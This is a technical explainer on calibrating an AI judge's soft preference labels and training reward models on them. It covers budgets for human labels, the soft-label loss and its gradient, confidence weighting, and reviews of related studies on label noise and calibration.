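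The next reward model trained on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the GPT-4o labels that looked safe. The researchers left out many of the doubtful ones. They repeated the cycle up to five times, usually on a quarter of the data, and had the final reward model relabel the full dataset. Test accuracy is the share of held-out human labels that the reward model matches. The win rate compares a chatbot trained by DPO on the resulting labels with the chatbot before that training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

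| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs labelled by people | 6% | 7% |
| Test accuracy, GPT-4o labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Test accuracy, routed labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, routed labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all labels from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

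Routing beat both random selection and a full set of human labels on both datasets, but the choice of pairs may not be the main reason. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues kept the routing but gave the human labels no extra weight and left the doubtful GPT-4o labels in. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The published comparisons don't include a test that uses human labels on randomly chosen pairs with the same extra weight and filtering, which would isolate the effect of routing.

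Xu and colleagues also report surprisingly high accuracy on summaries: 88.0%, and 89.6% after relabelling the full dataset. If two annotators agree on at most 77% of pairs, as in Lee and colleagues' data, even a perfect model can match one person's label on only about 87%. Xu and colleagues' human labels were therefore probably more consistent than single votes usually are. When labels are consistent, most of the judge's errors come from its own limitations, and routing helps most with such errors. The study used only hard labels, so it doesn't show how much routing would add to calibrated soft labels.

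### Dividing 500 labels across 10,000 pairs

The strict cut-off rule soon requires more human labels than a small budget allows. At the 90% target, the cascade abstained on 44% of summary pairs. In a pool of 10,000, people would have to label about 4,430 pairs, almost nine times a budget of 500. If the developer dropped the unlabelled pairs instead, the reward model would be trained on few close comparisons. With soft labels, the judge can label every pair, and people can label a random sample for calibration plus a few of the uncertain pairs.

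Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs have a corrected probability near 0.5, and the other 9,000 divide equally between raw confidences of 0.90 and 0.99, with the agreement rates from the 200-label example. The table adds up squared errors over the whole pool. The third column comes from uncertainty in the fitted temperature, and the last three give the error that routed votes remove, with one vote per uncertain pair:

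| Random labels | Routed labels | Error from the map | Removed by routing, λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 200 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 400 | 12.8 | 25.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Using the raw probabilities on the 9,000 confident pairs would give an error of about 156, so calibration is the first priority. A hundred random labels remove most of that error. The best use of the remaining labels depends on trust. If λ is 1, the best division is about 140 random labels and 360 routed ones. If λ is 4, anything between 300 and 400 random labels works about equally well, and routing makes little difference. If λ is 20, every label should go to calibration.

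The developer doesn't know λ at the start, so it makes sense to spend the budget in stages:

1. Label 300 random pairs, fit the map and test it by cross-validation.
2. Have two people label each of 50 uncertain pairs, which uses 100 labels, and count how often they disagree.
3. If they disagree on fewer than about 38% of the pairs, send the last 100 labels to other uncertain pairs. Otherwise, add 100 random pairs to the calibration sample.

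Both uses are worth the same at a disagreement rate of 38%. With 300 random labels already collected, one more reduces the map's error by about 0.014. A routed vote removes more error than that if λ is below about 3.2, the value that corresponds to the 38% rate. The estimate from 50 pairs is rough, but choosing the wrong use makes little difference to the error when the true rate is close to 38%.

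Labels from routed pairs should stay out of the calibration fit unless the developer weights them. Suppose people agree with the judge on 75% of the pairs where its raw confidence is 0.90. A second judge picks the other response on one fifth of these pairs, and people agree with the original judge on only half of that fifth. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain about 75 agreements. If the developer routes 60 pairs from the disputed fifth and adds their labels, the count becomes 105 out of 160, or 66%. The refitted map would give every pair at that confidence too low a label, and the reward margin would be 0.65 instead of 1.10. Selection weights would correct this, but fitting the map on the random labels alone is simpler and loses little.

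## Training the reward model on soft targets

Each pair in the pool now has a soft label q, the corrected probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response A. The reward model makes its own prediction, σ(m), from the reward margin m = r(A) − r(B). Training brings the two together by minimising the cross-entropy

L(m) = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m)).

This is the log loss used throughout, with the fraction q in place of a human choice of 0 or 1.

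### The gradient

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(m)) is −σ(m). Substituting both gives

dL/dm = −q(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − q)σ(m) = σ(m) − q.

The gradient with respect to the margin m is the predicted probability σ(m) minus the soft label q. Training moves the margin against the gradient, so the margin rises when the prediction is below q and falls when the prediction is above q. The margin settles where σ(m) = q, which is at m ≈ 0.85 for q = 0.7.

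With a soft target q, the loss stays above zero even when the reward model's predicted probability equals q. For q = 0.7 the minimum loss is 0.61, the entropy of a 70/30 split. A training loss of about 0.6 can therefore be a perfect fit, though a developer used to hard labels might mistake it for a failure to learn.

Standard cross-entropy functions usually accept fractional targets. The loss L(m) can also be written as log(1 + e^m) − qm, which makes the computation easy to check. Some training libraries accept only a chosen and a rejected response. With these, the developer can enter each pair twice, once with A as the winner and weight q, and once with B as the winner and weight 1 − q. The two weighted losses add up to L(m).

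### Three targets for a 70/30 pair

The developer could use q = 0.7 itself as the training target, draw a hard label at random that names A the winner with probability 0.7, or apply a threshold so that A, the judge's favourite, always wins. The table gives the gradient for each option at three margins. A negative gradient means that training raises the margin. The last row covers confidence weighting, which the next subsection explains.

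| Target | Margin 0 (prediction 0.50) | Margin 0.85 (0.70) | Margin 2.94 (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, 0.7 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Hard label, drawn at random | −0.50 or +0.50, average −0.20 | −0.30 or +0.70, average 0 | −0.05 or +0.95, average +0.25 |
| Hard label, judge's favourite | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Judge's favourite, weight 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

The random label has the same average gradient as the soft label at every margin, so it trains the model towards the same margin of 0.85. It adds noise to the gradient with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. If the reward model can't distinguish 100 such pairs, their labels average out, and the fitted margin has a standard error of 0.22. But a large network may be able to distinguish them, and over several passes through the data it can memorise each draw as if it were certain. Drawing new labels on every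 pass prevents this, but the developer already has q, so there is little reason to draw labels.

When the target is the judge's preferred response, the gradient is always negative. The margin keeps growing, at a slowing rate, until training stops or other pairs limit it, so its final size depends partly on the length of training and not on how people split. Calibration also has no effect here, because a temperature never changes which response the judge prefers.

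When a randomly chosen person votes between two responses, the probability that they pick the first is the share of people who prefer it. A calibrated soft label estimates that same share. Human votes and calibrated soft labels therefore train the reward model towards the same margin, or difference in reward between the two responses, so they can be combined in one loss.

### Confidence weighting

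Confidence weighting keeps the judge's favourite as a hard target but multiplies the pair's loss by a weight that grows with the judge's confidence. A common choice is w = 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the favoured response is better. The weight is 0 when q is 0.5, 0.4 when q is 0.7, and 1 when q is 1.

At a margin of zero, the weighted gradient equals the soft-label gradient exactly, as the first column of the table shows. The two then separate. The soft label stops raising the margin at 0.85, while the weighted hard label goes on raising it, only more slowly than an unweighted one would. The reason is that L(m) is linear in q, so the soft-label loss splits into two parts:

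soft-label loss = w × (loss for a hard label) + (1 − w) × (loss for a target of 0.5).

Confidence weighting keeps the first part and drops the second. The second part pulls the margin back towards zero, and for q = 0.7 it makes up 60% of the weight.

Giving a pair a weight near zero, which effectively drops it, can be the right choice when confidence is low because the judge doesn't know which response people prefer. The reward model can then learn from other pairs instead. When people really are split, the developer wants a soft target near 0.5, which pulls the difference between the two rewards towards zero. Low confidence usually mixes the two causes, so neither method suits every pair.

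In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) applied this weight to DPO and two related methods, which train chatbots without a reward model. They trained a small model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs in each dataset and had it label the other 70%. They then trained a larger model on those labels and measured how often an independent reward model scored its responses higher than those it gave before preference training. With DPO and a 13-billion-parameter model, this rate averaged 60.3% over three datasets with confidence weighting, 58.4% with human labels on the same pairs, and 57.9% with an earlier method that used a small model's labels unweighted.

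The last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because the earlier method also trains its small model differently. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the earlier method's small model produced labels that matched people's on only 52–53% of pairs, compared with 63–64% for the new method's. A more useful test changed only the formula. Replacing 2q − 1 with q, which gives a pair with q = 0.5 half the weight of a certain one instead of none, lowered the average from 72.7% to 69.4%. Afzali and colleagues report single runs, and these tests didn't include soft labels. The results support giving doubtful labels less influence, but they don't show whether weighting or soft labels would be the better way to do so.

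### Mixing human votes with judge labels

The combined loss adds the human votes to the judge's soft labels, with a weight λ on each of the latter:

total loss = Σ L(m; human vote) + λ Σ L(m; judge's soft label).

To see what λ means, take one pair with a soft label p from the judge and n human votes, of which v chose A. The gradient is (λ + n)σ(m) − (λp + v), which is zero when

σ(m) = (λp + v) / (λ + n).

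This is Lail's formula for combining votes with a prediction. So λ is the trust defined earlier (the number of human votes that one judge label is worth), and the developer doesn't need to compute the combined label first.

Training code can change the relative weight of human votes and judge labels without the developer noticing. If the code averages the loss within each source and adds the two averages, each of 500 human votes counts 20 times as much as each of 10,000 judge labels. The human votes must also be individual choices rather than majority votes, so that they match the soft labels.

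Trust describes errors that differ from pair to pair. Some of a judge's errors are the same across a whole type of pair, and these don't average out. In the earlier example of length bias, the map implied a margin of 1.39 on pairs where the judge favoured the longer response, while people's choices supported 1.10. At 75% agreement, n human votes estimate a margin with a variance of 1 / (0.75 × 0.25 × n), or 5.3/n. A shared error of size b leaves a squared error of b² however many pairs the judge labels. For estimating that margin, all the judge's labels together are therefore worth about 5.3/b² human votes:

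| Shared error in the margin | All judge labels together are worth | Weight on each of 10,000 judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 530 votes | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 59 votes | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 21 votes | 0.002 |

Weights this small would discard most of the information in the judge's labels about everything else, but with a weight of 1, a few hundred human votes would hardly change the margin. The calibration map is a better place to correct a shared error, for example with a separate temperature for pairs where the judge favours the longer response, because the correction then applies to all 10,000 labels. Human votes in the loss are most useful on pairs where the judge's labels carry little information, such as those the developer routed to people.

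The developer can choose the overall weight by training with a few values, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and comparing the results on held-out human votes. These recommendations come from the arithmetic above, not from an experiment.

If people and the judge answer different questions, the weight on the judge's labels affects the balance between the qualities they are judging. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained one preference model (their name for a reward model) on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Giving the AI labels more weight would make the final chatbot more cautious, regardless of which source was more reliable.

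### Choosing when to stop

A reward model that trains for too long starts to memorise individual pairs. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer scores the model on held-out pairs at intervals and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The held-out pairs should carry individual human votes, come from the random part of the human sample, not the routed part, and share no prompts with the training data.

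Log loss is a better criterion than accuracy for comparing checkpoints. Suppose people split 70/30 on every held-out pair, and the reward model predicts 0.70 for the more popular response. Its log loss is 0.61. If further training doubles every margin, the predictions rise to 0.84 and the loss rises to 0.68, but accuracy stays at 70% because the model still prefers the same responses. With 200 votes, the 0.066 difference in loss has a standard error of 0.027, so a doubling of the margins is detectable but a small change between neighbouring checkpoints is not.

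Judge-labelled pairs held out of training can help the developer choose more precisely when to stop. They are plentiful, and their soft labels are less noisy than single human votes, so they show clearly when memorisation begins. They can't reveal the judge's errors, because a reward model that copied those errors would still score well on them. The developer can use these pairs to narrow the choice to a few checkpoints, then use the human votes to pick one.

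With a budget of 500 human labels, the developer can use the same 300 random pairs for fitting the temperature and for early stopping, as long as the reward model never trains on them. Fitting one parameter to 300 votes makes the log loss on those votes only about 0.002 too low, and by much the same amount for every checkpoint. The votes on routed pairs go into the training loss. The developer needs new votes to measure final accuracy or calibration, having already used the old ones to choose the checkpoint and the weight.

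### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues compared soft and hard labels in the setting closest to this one. An AI judge labelled pairs of responses, a preference model learned from the labels, and reinforcement learning then trained a chatbot against that model. The judge read a randomly chosen principle from a list of 16 and picked the less harmful response. Its normalised token probabilities served as soft labels, which gave much better results than hard labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, as they had found on a set of 438 test comparisons.

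When the judge reasoned before labeling, nearly all its labels were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers clamped these labels, replacing any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest endpoint. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and 40–60% improved them further, so the researchers used the narrower range in their main experiments. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

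When almost every label is extreme, clamping to 40–60% turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6. The labels still record which response the judge preferred, but they no longer distinguish clear pairs from close ones. The target margin falls to 0.41, from 1.39 with the 20–80% range. People probably agreed with this judge more than 60% of the time, so calibration alone may not explain why the narrower range worked better. The preference model also learned helpfulness from human labels, and smaller harmlessness margins would have shifted the balance towards helpfulness. That could have offset the overly harsh responses to harmful prompts that the researchers noticed in overtrained chatbots.

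Bai and colleagues describe these comparisons as differences in the quality and variety of responses, but give no scores for the hard-label or 20–80% versions. The models also date from 2022. The comparisons are a reason to try soft labels, but they can't show how large a benefit to expect.

### Chatbot ratings fitted to soft labels

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, provide the numbers that Constitutional AI lacks, but for a simpler model, a Bradley-Terry model with one rating for each of 55 chatbots. They fitted it to comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Eight open-weight judges each labelled about 25,000 comparisons, scoring both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria and seeing each pair in both orders. The hard label recorded which response had the higher average score, or a tie. The soft label was σ(βs), where s is the difference in average score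 and β is a single number fitted to human votes, the counterpart of 1/T in temperature scaling. For each chatbot, they fitted β without the votes involving that chatbot, then compared the chatbot's rating from the judge's labels with its rating from human votes.

The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The researchers also gave each rating an interval meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time, with a width based on the errors for other chatbots:

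| Result, in Elo points unless marked | Hard labels | Calibrated soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating error over eight judges | 45.9 | 17.9 |
| Rating error, best to worst judge | 27.5 to 63.4 | 13.6 to 24.5 |
| Median interval width, narrowest to widest judge | 132 to 261 | 74 to 143 |
| Human ratings inside the interval | 89–98% | 92–96% |

An error of 45.9 points turns an even match into a predicted win rate of 57%, and an error of 17.9 points turns it into 53%. Soft labels corrected the distances between chatbots but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation with the human ratings moved by about 0.01 at most for any judge. Hard labels made the ratings of strong chatbots too high and those of weak ones too low, as one would expect when a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. Ties may explain part of this exaggeration, because about 40% of the human votes were ties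 and some judges declared far fewer.

The method depends on people agreeing with a judge more often when its two scores are further apart. On a set of French comparisons, two Qwen judges agreed with people only slightly more often as the score difference grew, and the fitted β dropped to about 0.13. Soft labels still reduced their rating errors, but the judges' rank correlations with the human ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 0.81 to 0.58. One of the two reversed its verdict on 47% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped. For the other five judges tested, a β fitted on the original data worked nearly as well on the French comparisons as one fitted on the French data.

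This is direct evidence that hard labels inflate Bradley-Terry margins and that one fitted number can correct most of the inflation. But a model with 55 parameters can't memorise 25,000 comparisons, and it never scores responses to new prompts. A reward model may gain more from soft labels because it can overfit, or less because its errors on new prompts have other causes.

### Soft labels from people and from models

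Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on either the full spread of annotators' votes or the majority vote. The three datasets covered the logical relation between two sentences, the politeness of a text and the content of ambiguous photographs. Training on the full spread raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs, which had 100 votes each, and didn't change it significantly on the other two datasets. Validation loss started to rise earlier with majority labels, a sign of overfitting.

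Singh and colleagues measured the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' votes by KL divergence, the amount by which log loss exceeds its lowest achievable value. They report that soft labels reduced this distance by 32% on average, but the reductions in their results table are 13%, 16% and 32% for the three datasets, which average 20%. Some reduction was almost certain, because training on soft labels minimises this distance. The majority vote is also a thresholded label, so the experiment doesn't show how soft labels compare with training on every individual vote.

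Collecting new votes can also correct wrong labels, which is a separate benefit from making labels soft. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the two separately on images of digits, with about six annotators per image. One dataset consisted of blends of two digits, with label distributions produced by a model. People's most common answer differed from the model's on about a third of these images. The table gives results for the strongest of three small networks on images where annotators disagreed:

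| Training labels | Accuracy against people's majority | KL divergence from people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Label distributions from the model | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority, hard | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human votes, soft | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Accuracy rose by 4.4 points when human majority labels replaced the model's labels, and by another 4.4 when those human labels were made soft. The first row matters most for a developer with a language-model judge. The model's soft labels left the network further from people's votes than hard human labels did, because the model was uncertain about different images than people were. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending their results to language tasks, and a current judge may match people better than that digit model did. Still, the result is a good reason to check a judge's soft labels against people's before training on them.

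In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) trained a small BERT model on a language model's uncorrected soft labels. GPT-5-nano scored single texts for qualities such as politeness and stated its confidence. The chosen score received that confidence as its probability, and the other scores shared the rest. The BERT model had an average ECE of 0.228 over nine tasks, compared with 0.403 for GPT-5-nano's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with a BERT model trained on hard labels, so the improvement may come from the training rather than the soft labels. Training a second model on uncorrected soft labels is also a poor substitute for a calibration map, since Platt scaling fitted on 1,000 labelled texts per task reduced GPT-5-nano's ECE to 0.023 in the same study.

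### When hard labels did better

The clearest contrary result comes from process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step. The step's soft label was the share of completions that reached the correct final answer, and its hard label was 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

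On 3 million samples, soft and hard labels performed about equally well. The researchers then kept only the 1.5 million samples where these labels and a language-model judge agreed on which step contained an error. After this filtering, hard labels were substantially better, both for choosing the best of eight solutions and for finding the first wrong step. The training loss may also have contributed to the difference, because the set-up they described used squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard labels.

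Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to what the labels measure. A step is either correct or not, whereas the soft label estimates how likely the language model is to solve the problem from that step. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 30% of completions succeed, the soft label averages 0.30, which trains the reward model to treat the step as probably wrong. The hard label is 1 unless all eight completions fail, which happens 6% of the time in this example. Hard labels are wrong more often for incorrect steps. If 5% of completions recover from the mistake, 34% of such steps still get a label of 1. Filtering with the judge can remove many of those errors, which would explain why hard labels gained so much from it.

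Unlike a process label, a 70/30 split between two summaries has no hidden correct answer. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the probability that a person prefers summary A, which here is 0.7, so it would be absurd to replace that with 1 because at least one person preferred A. The process labels failed as soft labels because they were probabilities of something other than the step being correct. Their failure doesn't show how a calibrated probability of correctness would perform.

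The result carries over to preference pairs with a right answer, such as two solutions to the same problem, and hard labels suit these pairs. Filtering by consensus carries over less well. Like dropping the pairs on which the judge abstains, it would remove most of the close comparisons, leaving mostly pairs with soft labels near 0 or 1.

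## How calibration error becomes reward-model error

A reward model that fits its soft labels exactly learns a margin equal to each label's logit, so an error in the logit becomes an equal error in the margin. Whether these errors differ between pairs matters more than their size. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly if every margin is too large by the same factor, but much smaller errors can reverse a ranking if they affect only some pairs.

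### One factor on every logit

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with true scores r, and every label has a logit k times too large. A reward model can match all these labels by giving each response a score of k × r. Multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the reward model still picks the right winner in every pair. It also picks the right response in best-of-n selection, where a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used this way only has to get the order right. They compare it to neural classifiers, which are useful for their accuracy even when they are overconfident.

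Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the rewards. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained chatbot and the starting one, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best policy under this objective gives a response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting chatbot. Only the ratio r/β matters, so if the scores are k times too large, multiplying β by k gives exactly the same chatbot.

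Suppose the starting chatbot is equally likely to write A or B, and the true margin is 1.39. With β = 1, training raises the probability of A to 0.80. If the labels stretch the margin by a factor of 2.2, to 3.05, the probability rises to 0.95. Setting β to 2.2 brings it back to 0.80.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for DPO when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The paper derives preference probabilities from a judge's scores between 0 and 1, using the difference between two scores as the margin, so no response can have a preference probability above σ(1), or 0.73, however bad the alternative is. The scale of the scores is arbitrary, and the choice of β has to compensate for it.

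This makes the uncertainty in a fitted temperature less worrying than it looked. The 200 labels used earlier gave T = 2.2, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.9. If the true value is in that interval, the margins are at most 18% too small or 32% too large, and no ranking changes.

The factor does matter if the developer keeps a β chosen for another reward model. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed, scaling them by 2.2 multiplies the trained chatbot's KL divergence from its starting point by 2.2², or almost five. That can reduce quality, because true reward first rises and then falls as the divergence grows. Earlier work found this pattern, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tries to explain it. The factor also matters when the developer adds the reward to another one, such as a separate safety score, because it changes the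 balance between them.

The factor may also differ between types of prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that the same reward score can correspond to different quality on a coding question and a creative writing prompt, which a single calibration map can't capture. In the earlier example, creative writing needed a temperature of 3.0 and code needed 1.3. If the developer uses 2.2 for both, margins are 1.36 times the right size on creative writing and 0.59 times the right size on code. The ranking of responses to any one prompt is still correct. But with a single β, the chatbot changes too much on creative writing, as if the penalty were 27% weaker, and too little on code, as if it were 69% stronger.

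### Errors that differ between pairs

Suppose the judge compares responses X and Y with the same third response. People prefer X to the third response 70% of the time and Y to it 75% of the time, so Y is better. The judge's labels are 0.80 for X and 0.75 for Y. Both labels correctly favour X and Y over the third response, and Y's label is exactly right. But the reward model learns a margin over the third response of 1.39 for X and 1.10 for Y, so it ranks X above Y, and best-of-n selection picks X instead of Y.

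The usual measures of calibration don't reveal this danger. If the true rate is q and the label is p, the label's expected log loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by the KL divergence

q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The table compares the labels above with labels whose logits are both exactly twice too large:

| | Both logits doubled | Only X's label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label for X (true rate 0.70) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
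| Label for Y (true rate 0.75) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average gap from the true rate | 0.147 | 0.050 |
| Excess log loss | 0.079 | 0.014 |
| Excess log loss after the best temperature | 0 | 0.006 |
| Better response ranked first | yes | no |

The doubled logits score much worse on both the average gap and the excess log loss, but they don't harm the ranking. The excess log loss that remains after fitting the best temperature is a better guide to ranking harm, because a temperature removes any error that multiplies every pair's logit by the same factor. A developer can't measure that remainder directly without knowing the true rates. But if a more flexible map, or a separate temperature for some group of pairs, lowers the held-out log loss by more than chance would explain, some of the error isn't a single factor shared by all pairs.

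A ranking reverses only when the errors in two margins differ by more than the true margins do. Most reversals therefore involve responses of similar quality and do little harm. In the example, 56% of people would choose Y over X. Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses does more harm, because the reward model is likely to overrate that response. Suppose the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the true rewards, best-of-n achieves on average 89% of the gain that a perfect reward model would give. If the two standard deviations are equal, it achieves 71%. Both percentages are the same for every n.

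Uneven errors don't require a judge that treats some kinds of response differently. They also arise when the judge's miscalibration follows the same curve on every pair but the curve isn't a constant factor. Suppose the agreement rates in the 200-label example (75% at a confidence of 0.90 and 88% at 0.99) are the true ones, and the judge makes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Raw confidence | Raw margin | True margin |
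|---|---|---|---|
| Y beats W | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| W beats Z | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| X beats Z | 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.99 |

Adding the first two rows puts Y above Z by 4.39 on the raw labels, but the true margin is 2.20. The raw labels therefore rank X above Y, although Y is slightly better. Dividing by a temperature of 2.2 leaves the order wrong because it shrinks every margin by the same factor. A map that matches both agreement rates corrects the order.

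Margins add up along every chain of comparisons only if the function f that turns a true margin into the label's margin satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). The only continuous functions with this property multiply by a constant. With any other curve, if the judge also compares the ends of a chain directly, no set of scores can match all the labels, so the reward model can only fit them approximately. A modest curve will reverse only close rankings, and 200 labels are too few to tell whether the curve is real.

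### Equal errors near 0.5 and near 1

The slope of the logit is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 0.5 and 101 at 0.99. A small error in a label therefore moves the margin much further when the label is close to 0 or 1:

| True rate | Label | Error in the margin | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.007 | 0.0025 |
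| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 0.041 | 0.0016 |

The last row has the smallest error in probability, but that error moves the margin eight times as far as the error in the first row. The Brier score penalizes it the least of the four. Log loss rises with the error in the margin, which is a reason to prefer log loss over the Brier score when choosing a calibration map for labels that will train a reward model.

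Sun and colleagues divide by the same p(1 − p) when they convert a bound on a reward model's probability error into a bound on its margin error. They conclude that the responses being compared should be fairly similar in quality. Accurate margins guarantee accurate probabilities, though not the reverse. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, so a margin error of 0.20 can change a probability by at most 0.05.

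A reward model approaches extreme margins slowly. At a margin of 2.94 it predicts 0.95, so a label of 0.99 gives a gradient of only −0.04. Early stopping may therefore prevent part of the error. The steepness of log loss can also cause problems when developers train the judge itself. Li and colleagues found that their squared-error reward beat their log-based one, and they suggest that the log-based reward's heavy penalties for confident mistakes may have made training unstable.

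### What no calibration map can repair

The Brier score splits into two parts. For each label value p, let c be the share of pairs with that label on which people chose A. Then

average (p − y)² = average (p − c)² + average c(1 − c).

The first term on the right measures calibration, and mapping every p to its c reduces it to zero. The second term, usually called refinement, depends on how well the judge's probabilities separate clear pairs from close ones. A strictly increasing map of p leaves refinement unchanged.

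The 200-label example shows the sizes involved:

| Labels | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.017 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| After T = 2.2 | 0.0002 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

The temperature removes nearly all the calibration error, but that was only about a tenth of the total squared error. Human disagreement accounts for much of the rest, contributing 0.125 if two people disagree on 25% of pairs. The remaining 0.022 comes from pairs that have the same confidence but different true rates, which would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points around the group's average. In this example, the judge's failure to tell such pairs apart adds slightly more squared error than its miscalibration did.

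The effect on the reward model depends on whether the differences between the pairs are related to features of the text that the model can detect. If they are, the reward model can learn the judge's bias, as in the earlier example of length. Otherwise, the errors average out over many pairs.

Agnihotri and Kapoor show how much refinement can differ between judges with nearly the same calibration. They tested a decision model and a token judge on 5,120 individual answers known to be correct or incorrect. After Platt scaling on 100 labels, the two had ECEs of 0.058 and 0.059, but their Brier scores were 0.184 and 0.222. About 47% of the answers were correct, so always predicting that rate would score 0.249. The decision model improved on this baseline by more than twice as much as the token judge did. Even with no calibration labels, it scored better than the token judge did with 1,600. Because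 the answers' correctness could be checked, human disagreement plays no part in these scores.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels are the closest available test of these derivations. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. Wu ran each condition with five random seeds for an 86-million-parameter model and three for a 2-billion-parameter model.

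Swapping a share s of the labels changes the average label for a pair from q to

s + (1 − 2s)q.

Random swaps make the labels underconfident. With 10% swaps, a true rate of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and the target margin falls from 2.94 to 1.82. With 30%, the rate becomes 0.68 and the margin 0.75, and with 50%, they become 0.50 and 0. The response that wins on average stays the same as long as fewer than 50% are swapped. If the reward model follows the average label, margins should shrink long before accuracy falls.

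The results roughly matched this prediction. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance with 50% swapped. The average margin halved at 16% swaps for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving at about 15% for pairs with a true rate of 0.95 and at up to 25% for near ties. The smaller model fits that range, but the larger model's margin halved at a higher swap rate than the formula predicts. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so the larger model may not have fully fitted its labels in any condition.

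Accuracy stayed fairly stable even though many preferences changed. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model preferred a different response from the cleanly trained model on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of preferences changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The swaps may not have caused all the changes, since two models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs. The correlation between a response's length and its reward also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped.

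Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins (easy pairs) or those with the smallest (hard pairs). Swapping the hard pairs erased nearly all of what the models learned, while swapping the easy pairs left most of it intact. In the smaller model, hard swaps changed 40% of test preferences and easy swaps changed 23%.

The derivation predicts the opposite. Swapping a label of 0.95 moves the target margin by 5.9, while swapping one of 0.55 moves it by only 0.4. In a simple model with one normally distributed feature and otherwise perfect labels, swapping the closest 30% of pairs leaves 86% of the initial gradient. Swapping the clearest 30% reverses the gradient, so the model starts by learning the wrong preference. Wu argues that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal, which is true of correctly labelled pairs because a reward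 model soon fits the clear ones and then learns little from them. But a swapped clear pair has a larger gradient than any other. Sorting the pairs in the wrong order would produce the reported pattern, so the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to decide which labels need the most care.

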